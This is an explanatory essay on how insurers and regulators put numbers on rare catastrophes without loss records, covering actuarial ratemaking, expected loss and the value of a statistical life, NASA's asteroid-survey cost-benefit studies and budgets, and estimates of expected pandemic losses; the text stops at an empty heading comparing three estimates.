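# How regulators have priced rare catastrophes without loss records, and what could transfer to AI

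## What it means to price a catastrophe without loss records

Insurers and regulators usually estimate a risk by counting how often the harm has happened and what it cost. Some catastrophes are too rare or too new for that. No asteroid has destroyed a city in recorded history, the world has had only a handful of severe reactor accidents, and artificial intelligence (AI) has not yet caused a disaster on that scale. Governments have still had to decide how safe a reactor must be, how much to spend on looking for asteroids, and how much damage to attribute to a ton of carbon dioxide. "Pricing" a catastrophe, in the loose sense that covers all of these decisions, means putting a number on the harm before it happens, using other evidence in place of loss records.

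### How actuaries price a common risk

An actuary, the specialist who calculates insurance rates, starts from past claims. *Principles of Ratemaking* (1988), a Casualty Actuarial Society paper, gives the example of an insurer that covered cars for 32,458 car-years and received 814 claims, or 25.08 per 1,000 car-years. If the average claim cost $4,000 (an invented figure), the insurer needs about $100 per car-year to pay its claims. Actuaries call this amount the pure premium. The textbook *Basic Ratemaking* (2016) defines it as total losses divided by total exposures (here, car-years), which equals claim frequency times average claim cost. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Insurance Industry Catastrophe Management Practices* (2001) lists what the customer pays on top of that: commissions and other expenses, taxes, the net cost of reinsurance (the insurance that insurers buy for themselves),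 and a return on the capital that the insurer has to hold.

Past claims are partly luck, as *An Introduction to Credibility* (Dean, 1997) points out, so an actuary also has to decide how far to trust them. A count of 814 independent claims can be trusted quite far, because chance alone would typically move it by about 29, or 3.5 percent. That is why one to five years of data are usually enough for ordinary property and casualty cover. According to the American Academy of Actuaries, this works when claims arrive at a predictable frequency and each policyholder's losses are independent of everyone else's.

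Catastrophes meet neither condition, since they cause no losses in most years and then affect many policyholders at once. American property insurers relied on historical losses anyway. According to the Actuarial Standards Board's *Proposed Revision of Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 39* (2026), before the early 1990s they usually calculated the ratio of catastrophe losses to other losses over 20 to 30 years and built that ratio into their rates.

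Hurricane Andrew exposed the weakness of the method in August 1992. AIR Worldwide's *Twenty-Five Years After Hurricane Andrew, AIR Analyzes the Impact* notes that Florida had gone 17 years without a major hurricane landfall, and puts the insured loss at $15.5 billion. At least 11 insurers became insolvent; Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) also cites an industry count of at least 16 failures over 1992 and 1993. The American Academy of Actuaries observed that the claims record for homeowners insurance went back only to 1960, and that intense hurricanes had been unusually scarce since then. Land use, population and building practices had also changed. Because the record was so short, the presence or absence of a single storm could change the rate substantially.

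Insurers largely replaced the old method for hurricanes and earthquakes with catastrophe models, which combine the physics of the hazard with a list of the insured buildings to produce a probability distribution of losses. California was slower to change than some other regulators, and long required insurers to base their rates for catastrophic fire on at least 20 years of their own losses, as Rex Frazier describes in *Ecology Law Quarterly*.

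A record without losses is weak evidence that a catastrophe is very unlikely. Thirty years without an event rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only yearly probabilities above roughly 1 in 10. Ruling out probabilities above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without an event, with the underlying risk unchanged throughout. Hurricane modelers can work around this because meteorologists have longer weather records and understand storms fairly well. Modelers of other hazards have less to work with. In 2001 the American Academy of Actuaries gave nuclear hazard as an example of a peril that private insurers may decline because they cannot easily quantify it. The Actuarial Standards Board, whose 2026 draft mentions AI as a possible new source of catastrophic liability claims, recommends that actuaries consider scenario analysis where no suitable probabilistic model exists. An actuary using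 scenario analysis specifies an event and works out the size of the resulting loss, but still needs another source for the event's probability.

### Expected loss, with an example

The central quantity is the expected loss, which is each event's annual probability multiplied by the loss it would cause, summed over all the events under consideration. Someone has to supply the probabilities and losses, but the definition doesn't require them to come from a claims record. The arithmetic is the same for a car accident as for a reactor accident.

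If a catastrophe has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening in any year and would kill 100,000 people, its expected loss is 10 deaths a year, although in nearly every year the actual number is zero.

US agencies compare those deaths with the cost of preventing them by using the value of a statistical life (VSL), the sum a government will spend to prevent one expected death. Economists derive it from what people pay or accept for small changes in risk. Wages are one source, because workers demand extra pay for dangerous jobs. Regulation's *Risk Perceptions* (1991) put that extra pay at more than $100 billion a year in the United States. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job that adds 1 in 10,000 to their yearly chance of dying. Their employers are then paying $10 million for one expected death, so the VSL is $10 million. At that value, the catastrophe has an expected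 cost of $100 million a year. A safeguard that removed the risk would be worth buying for up to $100 million a year, and one that halved it for up to $50 million. Comparing a measure's cost with the money value of the harm it should prevent is called cost-benefit analysis.

Agencies do not agree on the VSL. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives $14.2 million, which would raise the $100 million to $142 million. The Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed in 2023 to double the adult figure for children. The economist W. Kip Viscusi objected that there was "no sound rationale" for this, in a comment that a notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites. These disputes move the answer by a factor of two or less. An error in the probability can do much more damage:

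| Yearly probability | Expected deaths a year | Expected cost a year (VSL of $10 million) | Chance of 50 years without the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | $1 billion | 95.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | $100 million | 99.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | $10 million | 99.95% |

A safeguard that removed the risk for $50 million a year would be a good buy if the true probability were 1 in 10,000 and a waste of money if it were 1 in 100,000. Fifty years without a catastrophe would be almost no help in telling which is correct, because such a run is very likely at either probability.

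Real hazards also come in many sizes. An exceedance curve gives, for each size of loss, the yearly probability of a loss at least that large. An insurer that can tolerate losing more than $100 million only once in a century checks that its curve is no higher than 1 percent at $100 million. The area under the whole curve is the expected loss. When much or most of that area comes from the rarest and largest events, the distribution has a fat tail. Suppose that disasters that are ten times rarer are also twenty times deadlier. Each tenfold step in rarity then doubles the contribution to expected loss, so a record that contains many small disasters can still miss most of the risk. Some economists think climate change has a fat tail.

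The price also depends on when the catastrophe would happen, because analysts scale down future costs and benefits by a yearly rate, called the discount rate, to compare them with present ones. The catastrophe in the example would cost $1 trillion (100,000 deaths at $10 million each). If it were certain to happen exactly a century from now, it would count as about $52 billion today at a discount rate of 3 percent, and about $1.2 billion at 7 percent. The choice of rate makes little difference for an accident that could happen this year or next, but for slow harms it can affect the result more than everything else in the calculation.

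### Four things that get called a price

Regulators who talk about pricing a catastrophe have set four different kinds of figure, which are easy to confuse.

Regulators have set money values per unit of harm, such as dollars per statistical life, per unit of radiation dose or per ton of carbon dioxide. They can value a statistical life without estimating how likely any particular catastrophe is, but to value a ton of carbon dioxide they have to estimate how likely bad outcomes from warming are, since the expected damage depends on those probabilities.

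Regulators have also set limits on probability. A rule that the accident in the example must be no likelier than 1 in 100,000 a year doesn't require a money value, and it doesn't specify how much compliance may cost. But checking that a plant meets the limit requires an estimate of the accident's probability, which the loss record does not provide.

A preparedness budget, by contrast, is the sum a legislature allocates to measures such as telescopes or vaccine stockpiles. Officials can derive it from an expected loss, but legislators can also settle on it by bargaining, without estimating a probability. The size of a budget is therefore weak evidence of how large anyone thought the risk was.

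Finally, there are insurance premiums and the liability caps that often go with them. An insurer that charged $100 million a year for the catastrophe above would need 10,000 years to collect the $1 trillion it might owe next year, and no insurer can hold that much capital. A legislature can make cover possible by capping what the operator owes. With a cap of $10 billion, the insurer's expected payout falls to $1 million a year, and the other 99 percent of the loss stays with the victims or the state. The premium then covers only the loss up to the cap, though it may look like the market's price for the whole catastrophe.

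### Why governments want a number

Some of the reasons are administrative. US executive orders require agencies to analyze the costs and benefits of major rules. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) argue in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that these analyses also let the public see what a rule does for them and let an agency compare alternatives. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tightened its standard for fine particles in 2024, it advertised as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent. Agencies publish such figures to justify their rules to the public, even though in many cases the law does not allow them to base the decision on the comparison.

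A more ambitious reason for pricing is to treat risks consistently. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cite an estimate that the US government could save 60,000 more lives a year at no additional cost if it spent its money on different risks. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), they try to explain why it doesn't. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily an example comes to mind, a shortcut that psychologists call the availability heuristic. After a vivid event, people who know little about the risk adopt what others seem to believe. People who have doubts keep quiet or pretend to agree, because dissent would damage their social standing. Each new expression of alarm makes the danger easier to call to mind, which persuades more people. Kuran and Sunstein call this self-reinforcing process an availability cascade, and add that activists,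 companies and politicians can start one deliberately.

Their main case is Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, on top of more than 21,000 tons of buried chemical waste. Local newspapers reported residents' fears from 1976, and a resident named Lois Gibbs organized a campaign that reached national television. President Carter declared an emergency in 1978 and in 1980 ordered the relocation of 700 more families. That year Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up waste sites, with $1.6 billion for the first five years; by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion. Later studies by state and federal health agencies, in Kuran and Sunstein's telling, found no abnormal health trends among the residents. (Their account draws heavily on Gibbs's memoir and on a book by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky.)

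They propose requiring cost-benefit analysis, as one remedy among several, to act as a "common-sensical brake" on measures that would do little good. Their example is a proposal to make small children fly in their own safety seats. Analysts found that it would lead families to drive instead, which is more dangerous, and would increase deaths overall. The finding helped to defeat the proposal.

Kuran and Sunstein accept that cascades sometimes draw attention to a real and neglected problem. The brake worked in these cases because people could check the alarm against soil samples, health surveys and road deaths. They have much less to check against when a catastrophe has no record. The availability heuristic may even lead people to underrate such a disaster, because nobody can remember one. Kuran and Sunstein allow for this when they ask the White House office that reviews regulations to make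 sure that major risks receive attention too. For an event that has never happened, an expected-loss figure may be more useful for drawing attention to the risk than for restraining alarm about it.

The standard reply is that a number built on guesses gives a decision more authority than the evidence supports. Kuran and Sunstein offer some support for this in a footnote, writing that where prediction is especially hard, experts with models tend to be more overconfident than laypeople who realize how little they know. The EPA recently acted on this argument. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) reports that on January 12, 2026, the agency stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. The agency said its past figures had given the public "a false sense of precision."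 According to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), a spokesperson said the agency would still consider the health effects.

Hubbell and Krupnick respond that the way to avoid false precision is to publish ranges and probability distributions, as the EPA had done for decades. They also note that the agency kept its cost estimates and discussed their uncertainty in six lines. In an email quoted by Planet Detroit, Viscusi said the change assigns a value of zero to expected lives saved.

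The critics seem clearly right about fine particles, because decades of health studies support the ranges. The EPA's argument is stronger where the probability itself is a guess. A realistic range for the catastrophe in the example might run from $10 million to $1 billion a year, which would leave many decisions unsettled. But regulators who refuse to calculate still rely on a guess. A government that pays $50 million a year to remove the risk is acting as if the probability were at least 1 in 20,000, even if nobody writes that down. Federal guidance recommends a version of this backward calculation when agencies cannot quantify a benefit.

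How far a figure can be trusted therefore depends on what evidence was used in place of the missing losses. Asteroids come first because craters and telescope surveys provide something close to a frequency. Pandemics come next, with a short and uneven historical record. For reactors, engineers calculate a probability from the failures of individual components, and regulators have set safety goals and a price for radiation dose alongside those calculations. The social cost of carbon is based on simulation models. Break-even analysis and capped liability are used when there is no model or nobody trusts it enough. AI comes last because it has no frequency evidence.

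## Asteroid impact rates from craters and telescopes

Astronomers estimate how often asteroids of a given size hit the Earth by counting craters and asteroids. In 2002 NASA, the US space agency, appointed a team of scientists who used these counts to calculate the expected casualties in an average year. The team compared the benefit of reducing that number with the cost of new telescopes. Their report, *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003), became the basis for a search target that Congress wrote into law.

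The team studied near-Earth objects, the asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them near the Earth. About a fifth have orbits that come within 7.5 million kilometers of the Earth's, and astronomers call these potentially hazardous. Comets from the outer solar system accounted for about 1 percent of the risk, so the team recommended leaving them out of the search.

### Counting craters and asteroids

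The first estimates came from the Moon. Dated rock samples give the age of a lunar plain, so the number of craters on it, divided by its area and age, gives an impact rate. Earth's record is much poorer because water and plate tectonics have erased most of its craters. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), a study requested by Congress, reports just over 170 established craters on Earth.

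Estimating an asteroid's size from its crater is imprecise. Meteor Crater in Arizona is only 50,000 years old and well preserved, yet the 2003 team estimated that the iron asteroid that made it was about 60 meters across, while the Council's figure is 40 meters. The larger asteroid would have had more than three times the mass of the smaller one.

Telescopes count asteroids more directly, but they miss those that are small, dark or far away. Researchers can correct for this by simulating the survey to estimate the chance that it would have detected an asteroid of a given size and orbit. If that chance is 1 in 5 and the survey found 40 such asteroids, there are probably about 200. Researchers can also use repeat sightings. If 60 of the 100 asteroids that a survey observes are already in the catalog, the catalog was about 60 percent complete. For small asteroids, they can check their estimates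 against military sensor records of asteroids exploding in the atmosphere. The largest of these in a typical year is about 4 meters across.

The telescope counts and the explosions agreed fairly well, while the lunar craters implied fewer small asteroids. The team fitted a single size-frequency distribution to the evidence:

N = 942 × D^(−2.354)

Here N is the number of near-Earth asteroids wider than D kilometers. Halving the diameter multiplies N by about five. The team also calculated from the orbits of known asteroids that any one potentially hazardous object has about a 1 in 120 million chance of hitting the Earth in a given year. About 198 such objects are wider than a kilometer, so one should hit roughly every 600,000 years.

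### From impact rates to casualties

The team divided asteroids into 26 size classes and estimated the damage for each. In the class from 141 to 177 meters, the formula gives 8,380 potentially hazardous objects, so one should hit about every 14,000 years. Using blast calculations for stony asteroids, the team estimated that an impact would destroy everything within about 40 kilometers. That area is just under one hundred-thousandth of the Earth's surface, so an impact at a random place would kill an average of 58,000 of the 6 billion people then alive. Spread over 14,000 years, that averages about 4 deaths a year.

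Most impacts would kill nobody, because they would happen over oceans or empty land. To see how the deaths would be distributed, the team simulated impacts at every point on a population map:

| Deaths from the blast of a single impact | Average interval between such impacts |
|---|---|
| More than 10 | 1,500 years |
| More than 10,000 | 3,400 years |
| More than 100,000 | 9,700 years |
| More than 1 million | 70,000 years |
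| More than 10 million | 1.6 million years |

This is an exceedance curve for an event with no loss record. Estimated deaths from blast damage total about 61 a year across all asteroid sizes.

Impacts at sea were harder to model. Using a simulation of the waves and the population near the shore, the team estimated that about 182 people a year would be in the flooded zone. Most would be able to evacuate, and the team thought that perhaps 10 percent would die. It kept the full number as a stand-in for property damage, but the later cost-benefit calculation appears to value each of those people as a life lost.

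The largest asteroids could throw up enough debris to change the climate and cause worldwide famine. The team had no data on this, so it assumed that an asteroid about 1.6 kilometers wide would kill 10 percent of humanity, the next size class 20 percent, and so on up to 90 percent at 10 kilometers. These assumptions gave an estimate of about 1,011 deaths a year.

The three kinds of damage together came to about 1,250 casualties a year before any search. About 80 percent were due to asteroids that strike less than once in a million years, so the distribution has a fat tail.

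### Why a survey lowers the estimate

The 2003 report's headline figure was much lower, at 293 casualties a year, because the team counted only asteroids that it expected to remain undiscovered in 2008. Discovering asteroids can lower the estimated risk without changing their paths. The National Research Council explains that each asteroid follows a fixed course, apart from small disturbances, and either will or won't hit the Earth over a given period. The yearly probability reflects ignorance about which ones will. Once astronomers find an asteroid and calculate its orbit, they judge it individually instead of applying the average rate. They can nearly always rule out an impact for the next century.

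Asteroids about 2 kilometers wide, for example, accounted for 214 expected deaths a year before any search. The team projected that 16 percent would still be undiscovered in 2008, leaving 34 expected deaths a year.

A search can also raise the estimate. In early 2025 astronomers were tracking the asteroid 2024 YR4, which had some chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032. According to the trade-press reports collected in *Startvorbereitung von NEO Surveyor* (2025), the probability reached 3.1 percent on February 18 and fell to 0.36 percent three days later. The peak was about 30 times the average yearly chance of an impact by anything big enough to get through the atmosphere.

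This rise and fall is normal. Astronomers start with a wide range of places where the asteroid could be on the date in question, and the impact probability is roughly the share of that range that the Earth takes up. As new observations narrow the range, the Earth's share grows, until the range no longer includes the Earth and the probability drops sharply.

If the range had narrowed to the Earth instead, the survey would have saved lives only if someone had deflected the asteroid or evacuated the area. The 2003 team assumed that decades of notice would be enough to deflect an asteroid. It credited the search with all the lives and property saved, but counted only the cost of the search itself.

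### What a search is worth

The team valued each casualty at $1.6 million by scaling down a US value of a statistical life of about $7 million by the ratio of world to US income. It added $98,000 per person for infrastructure, equal to 20 years of average world output. With these values, 293 casualties a year cost about $500 million annually.

A search reduces this cost in two ways. Cataloging an asteroid years before impact leaves time to deflect it, which would save both people and buildings, and the catalog stays useful after the search ends. A telescope can also spot an uncataloged asteroid days or months before it hits, which is enough time to evacuate people but not to save buildings. This second benefit lasts only while the telescope is operating.

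The team simulated 28 possible systems, allowing for weather, moonlight and the brightness of the sky, and estimated what each would cost to build and run for ten years. A one-meter telescope on Mauna Kea in Hawaii would cost $31.6 million and produce benefits worth 131 times that within ten years. The most expensive system, a telescope in a Venus-like orbit combined with one on the ground, would cost $416.8 million and return more than ten times that. Under the central estimate of the hazard, every system would pay for itself in its first year.

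Most of the benefit comes from the first, cheap telescope, so these ratios don't show how much to spend. Multiplying the published returns by the costs gives a ten-year benefit of about $4.1 billion for the Mauna Kea telescope, and $4.6 billion for a one-meter telescope in low Earth orbit costing $222.8 million. The orbiting telescope costs $191 million more and adds about $470 million of benefit. It is still worth buying, but wouldn't be if the casualties were overestimated by a factor of three.

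Over a century, the extra benefit grows to more than $10 billion because the catalog keeps its value. But the team's worksheet adjusted only for inflation, so a benefit in 2100 counted for as much as one in 2010. At a discount rate of 7 percent, the extra benefit would be closer to $1 billion.

The team based its target on its judgment that eliminating 90 percent of the risk from asteroids smaller than a kilometer was realistic, not on a comparison of extra costs with extra benefits. It calculated that this goal required a catalog of 90 percent of the potentially hazardous objects larger than 140 meters. Several systems could complete this catalog within 20 years, for $236 million to $397 million. The remaining risk would be less than 30 casualties a year.

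### Corrections in 2010 and 2017

The formula's estimate for large asteroids held up well. It gives 942 near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometer. Stokes, Barbee and colleagues repeated the exercise for NASA in *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization* (2017) and estimated 934. The formula did worse for smaller asteroids. It implies about 96,000 larger than 140 meters, compared with about 25,000 in the 2017 report.

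The damage estimates changed even more. By 2010 the National Research Council had several objections to the 2003 figures. The team had used inconsistent numbers of tsunami deaths in its calculation and might have overestimated the waves. A 1968 study of nuclear explosions at sea had found that the resulting waves would probably break on the continental shelf. However, newer simulations suggested that asteroids exploding in the air do more damage than the team had assumed. Alan Harris, an astronomer on the 2003 team, revised the calculation and put the remaining risk at 91 deaths a year, though the Council warned that the reduction for tsunamis might not be justified.

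The 2017 team, which projected the risk remaining in 2023, estimated 180 casualties a year and valued the loss at $757 million. It attributed 95 percent of the risk to global climate effects, about 5 percent to smaller impacts on land and only around 1 percent to tsunamis, down from 53 percent in 2003. Estimated casualties from global effects had roughly doubled, from 88 a year to about 170. The number of large asteroids had barely changed and surveys had found more of them, so the increase presumably came from the damage model.

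These revisions weakened the original reason for the 140-meter target. The 2003 team chose it to address smaller asteroids, which were then estimated to account for about 70 percent of the remaining risk. By 2017 the estimate for them was only about 10 casualties a year. Stokes and colleagues still favored the target, partly because any search that could find 140-meter asteroids would also find most of the large ones still undiscovered. They expected that meeting the target would bring the total below 80 casualties a year. They concluded that this required a space telescope, and put the cost at $750 million to $2 billion.

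The team's figures still support the purchase. Removing 100 of the 180 casualties would be worth about $420 million a year at the team's valuation, so even the most expensive system would pay for itself within about five years of completing the catalog.

### From estimates to mandates and money

The first official target, the Spaceguard goal of 1998, was to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects larger than a kilometer by the end of 2008. The argument for it was based on expected losses. Astronomers had estimated in 1992 that an impact with global effects happened about once in a million years and could kill a billion people or more, which averages out to a thousand deaths a year. The survey ran slightly late, and in 2010 the National Research Council put the share found at nearly 85 percent.

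In 2005 Congress adopted the 140-meter target in the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act, with a deadline of the end of 2020, but provided very little money to meet it. The Planetary Society, which lobbies for space exploration, reports in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* that spending did not begin to rise sharply until 2010, when the White House proposed a fivefold increase. By 2019 NASA was spending $150 million a year, 40 times as much as in 2009. In *The Space Advocate* (2023), the group says that NASA once spent less on planetary defense than on employee travel.

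One difficulty was that the search had to compete for NASA's science budget. In Discover's *NASA Has the Asteroid Protection Plan, But Where's the Money?*, the former astronaut Ed Lu argues that a project meant to protect lives shouldn't have to compete on how much new science it would do.

NASA missed the 2020 deadline. Axios' *Who's really spending longtermist billions* (2022) reported that Congress was still pushing the agency to reach the target and had given it $142.7 million a year for planetary defense, $55 million more than NASA requested.

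By then NASA had also tested a deflection. In September 2022 its 1,260-pound DART spacecraft deliberately crashed into Dimorphos, a small asteroid orbiting a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. The program cost $324.5 million, about as much as one of the search systems the 2003 team had priced. The test made it more credible that someone could deflect an asteroid, as had been assumed, but only with enough notice. The National Research Council had pointed out that a deflection takes years to decades, so a government may have to start one before it knows the asteroid will hit.

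NEO Surveyor, a telescope that will search in infrared light, should meet the target. NASA's *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026) gave a launch date of no earlier than September 2027. In October NASA (2026) announced that the sunshade was ready. A launch in September 2027 would come almost seven years after the deadline for completing the catalog.

The telescope now takes up most of the planetary defense budget. For fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, the White House requested $304.2 million for planetary defense, including $266.3 million for the telescope, according to NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025). Congress raised the telescope's funding to $300 million, as The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget* reports. If the rest of the program received what the White House requested, the total was about $338 million.

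The White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 46 percent for fiscal 2027 (Dreier, 2026, *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*). The House Appropriations Committee's bill would instead provide at least $283.7 million for the telescope (SpacePolicyOnline, *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*). In NASA's 2025 plan, total planetary defense spending falls to $81 million in fiscal 2028, after the agency has paid for most of the telescope.

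### How far the budget followed the numbers

Scientists can measure how often asteroids hit, and a search can remove most of the risk, so asteroids seem like the best case for setting a budget by expected loss. But the National Research Council described the largest impacts as a "zero times infinity" problem, because they have almost no chance of happening and would cause almost unlimited devastation, and taken literally, zero times infinity has no definite value.

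In practice, neither the impact frequency nor the death toll reaches its extreme. The 2003 figures for asteroids about 5 kilometers wide are one impact every 50 million years and the death of 60 percent of humanity, an average of 73 deaths a year. The Council thought the impact frequencies were accurate to about a factor of two. It was much less confident in the death toll, because estimates of how big an asteroid must be to cause a global catastrophe are very crude. Still, the toll can't exceed the world's population. A more basic objection is that the method treats the death of everyone at once as no worse than the same number of deaths spread over millions of years. People who think human extinction would be a separate and greater loss will find the result too low.

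Congress took the 140-meter threshold directly from the 2003 report, but the timing and amount of spending are harder to explain by the report's calculation. In the early 2000s NASA was spending about $4 million a year on a risk that its own team valued at about $500 million a year. Spending rose about fortyfold in the decade after 2009, although both later estimates of the risk were lower than the one from 2003. Dreier (2023), in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew by More Than 4000%*, links the mandates to events that people could see or imagine: a close approach by an asteroid in 1989, a comet's collision with Jupiter in 1994, and the discovery in 2004 of Apophis, an asteroid that briefly seemed to have a real chance of hitting the Earth in 2029. He also notes that advocates had been making the basic arguments for decades before funding rose.

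The National Research Council compared the spending to an insurance premium, except that this premium pays for preventing the disaster. It did not try to derive a budget from expected deaths, and wrote that how much to spend "requires a political, not a scientific, answer." It did compare asteroids with earthquakes, which had killed about 20 Americans a year on average and on which the United States was spending well over $100 million a year, or at least $5 million per expected death. At that rate, the 91 asteroid deaths the Council expected worldwide each year would justify about $455 million a year. Only about four of those deaths would be American, and counting those alone would justify about $20 million. The current budget is much closer to $455 million, while the 2009 budget was below $20 million.

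## Pandemic losses from a short historical record

Economists who estimate pandemic losses have a record of actual deaths, which the asteroid team lacked. But the record is short and dominated by the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed a larger share of humanity than all the other influenza pandemics since 1700 with usable death tolls put together.

The best-known estimate of the expected loss from influenza pandemics is about 720,000 deaths and $500 billion a year, or 0.6 percent of world income (Fan, Jamison and Summers, *Pandemic risk*, 2017). Most pandemics in the historical record are of a kind that accounts for few of those deaths.

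### From seven pandemics to 720,000 deaths a year

The longer account of the method, Fan, Jamison and Summers (2018), lists the pandemics for which historians have usable figures:

| Influenza pandemic | Deaths (millions) | Deaths per 10,000 people worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 1729 | 0.4 | 6 |
| 1781–82 | 0.7 | 8 |
| 1830–33 | 0.8 | 7 |
| 1898–1900 | 1.2 | 7 |
| 1918–20 | 20–50 | 110–270 |
| 1957–58 | 1.0 | 3 |
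| 1968–69 | 1–2 | 3–6 |

The simplest estimate would spread these deaths over the 315 years to 2015 and scale them to that year's population of 7.35 billion. That gives between 340,000 and 720,000 deaths a year, depending on which estimate of the 1918 pandemic's toll is used. Without that pandemic, it gives about 80,000.

Fan and colleagues instead divided pandemics into two groups, using a threshold of 10 deaths per 10,000 people (about 7 million deaths in 2015). For the moderate group, they relied on history and assumed two pandemics a century, each killing an average of 2.5 people per 10,000, which comes to 37,000 deaths a year. Oddly, 2.5 is lower than the rate for any pandemic in their table, but doubling it would barely change the total.

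For severe pandemics, history offered only 1918. So they turned to a commercial catastrophe model that AIR Worldwide had built for insurers. They did not have the full results, only a few published points for the United States, and they fitted an exceedance curve to those:

r = (1 + 5.4s)^(−4/3)

Here r is the yearly probability of a pandemic that kills at least s Americans per 10,000. AIR expected a repeat of 1918 to kill 8.8 per 10,000 and to happen once every 100 to 200 years; the curve gives 175. For a pandemic that kills 30 per 10,000, AIR estimated 1,000 years and the curve gives 875. Fan and colleagues also tried an exponential curve, which has a thinner tail, and calibrated it to the same expected loss from severe pandemics. It gave almost the same interval for a repeat of 1918, but 27 million years for the larger pandemic.

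Fan and colleagues treat 4 deaths per 10,000 Americans as the threshold for a severe pandemic. The area under the fitted curve beyond that threshold is 0.18 deaths per 10,000 a year. This area leaves out the first 4 deaths per 10,000 in each severe pandemic, and including them would raise the severe total by about a third. To extend the estimate to the world, they used AIR's ratios, which put death rates in the poorest countries at ten times the rate in rich ones. They estimated 680,000 deaths a year from severe pandemics and 720,000 from all pandemics, with a margin of error that they judged to be 40 percent either way.

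The ratios are among the most influential numbers in the calculation. If everyone faced the American death rate, severe pandemics would cause about 130,000 expected deaths a year instead of 680,000. But the ratios did badly in their first real test, COVID-19. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, cite World Health Organization estimates of 11 excess deaths per 10,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa in 2020 and 2021, compared with 28 in the United States. They suggest, perhaps rightly, that poor reporting and Africa's young population explain much of this, and that another disease could behave differently.

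### Putting a value on the deaths

Fan and colleagues valued a 1-in-10,000 increase in a person's yearly risk of death at 1.6 percent of average income in rich countries, with the share falling as countries get poorer, to 0.7 percent in the poorest. This implies a value of a statistical life of about $6.6 million in rich countries and $55,000 in the poorest. They then adjusted for age, so that the death of someone with more years left counts for more.

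Estimated pandemic losses total $490 billion a year, with a range of $290 billion to $690 billion. Rich countries account for 4 percent of the expected deaths but 37 percent of the dollar losses. The 2003 asteroid team avoided this disparity by assigning the same value to every life in the world.

The familiar figure of $500 billion a year is rounded and covers only deaths. *The Inclusive Cost of Pandemic Influenza Risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2016) adds $80 billion a year in lost income, taken from earlier studies, for a total of $570 billion, or 0.7 percent of world income. About 95 percent of the cost comes from pandemics that would kill more than 7 million people. A severe pandemic would cost roughly 60 times the yearly average.

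They compared their result with estimates of the damage from global warming, which ranged from 0.2 to 2 percent of world income, and argued that pandemics were getting far too little attention for a problem of that size.

### Why the average is unreliable

Epidemics grow by multiplication, so small differences in growth rate make large differences in the death toll. An outbreak that doubles every week for 20 weeks ends about a thousand times larger than one that doubles every two weeks. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, points out that the growth rate can be statistically well behaved while the death toll has no definable average.

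In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) assembled 395 epidemics of all kinds from 1600 to 1945, of which 182 had known death tolls. They stopped at 1945 because vaccines and effective treatments cut many later epidemics short. They measured intensity as deaths per thousand people in the world per year. Among the larger epidemics, they found that the probability of exceeding a given intensity is inversely proportional to that intensity raised to the power 0.71. Raising the intensity tenfold therefore cuts the probability to about one-fifth, so each tenfold range of intensity contributes about twice as much to the expected loss as the range below it.

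If that pattern continued forever, the expected loss would be infinite. A pandemic can't kill more people than there are, so the expected loss is finite, but it depends on how far the analyst extends the curve beyond anything that has happened. In a 2021 conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extended it far enough to estimate that a pandemic killing most of humanity would occur more than once every 12,000 years. The most intense epidemic in their data killed about 0.6 percent of humanity a year.

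Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, used a corrected version of the same curve but cut it off at 17.8 deaths per thousand people a year. That was the intensity of the 1918 pandemic if it killed 100 million people, the highest credible estimate. They call this cutoff conservative. By their formula, extending the curve to human extinction would multiply expected deaths by about three and a half.

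Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, looked further back, at 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. They argue that this average is almost certainly too low, because a sample of this size probably lacks the very large events that would raise it. To correct for this, they transformed the data so that no death toll could exceed the world's population, fitted a curve to the largest third of the epidemics, and calculated an implied average of 7 million.

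Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, objected that the data do not settle the shape of the tail. A log-normal distribution, which always has a finite average, fits the 72 epidemics equally well. Corral simulated 72 epidemics from the log-normal, and they passed the same graphical tests that Cirillo and Taleb had used as evidence of an infinite average. Cirillo and Taleb's own estimate is also imprecise, at only 1.2 standard errors from the point where the average becomes finite.

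Corral seems to be right about the statistics, but the parameters he fitted for his alternative give an average of about 25 million deaths per epidemic. More than half of that comes from epidemics with death tolls larger than the world's population. Capping each death toll at the population still leaves an average of about 14 million, nearly three times the sample average. So the sample average is too low on either view.

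Fan and colleagues treat the expected loss as a rough but usable guide to how much attention pandemics deserve. Cirillo and Taleb think governments should plan for the extremes rather than rely on an average, as Dutch engineers do when they build dikes to withstand the highest plausible sea level. In practice, dike builders still need a probability for the height they choose, so this approach still requires estimating the tail. But it avoids adding up losses across the whole tail, including the part nobody has ever observed.

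### Three estimates compared

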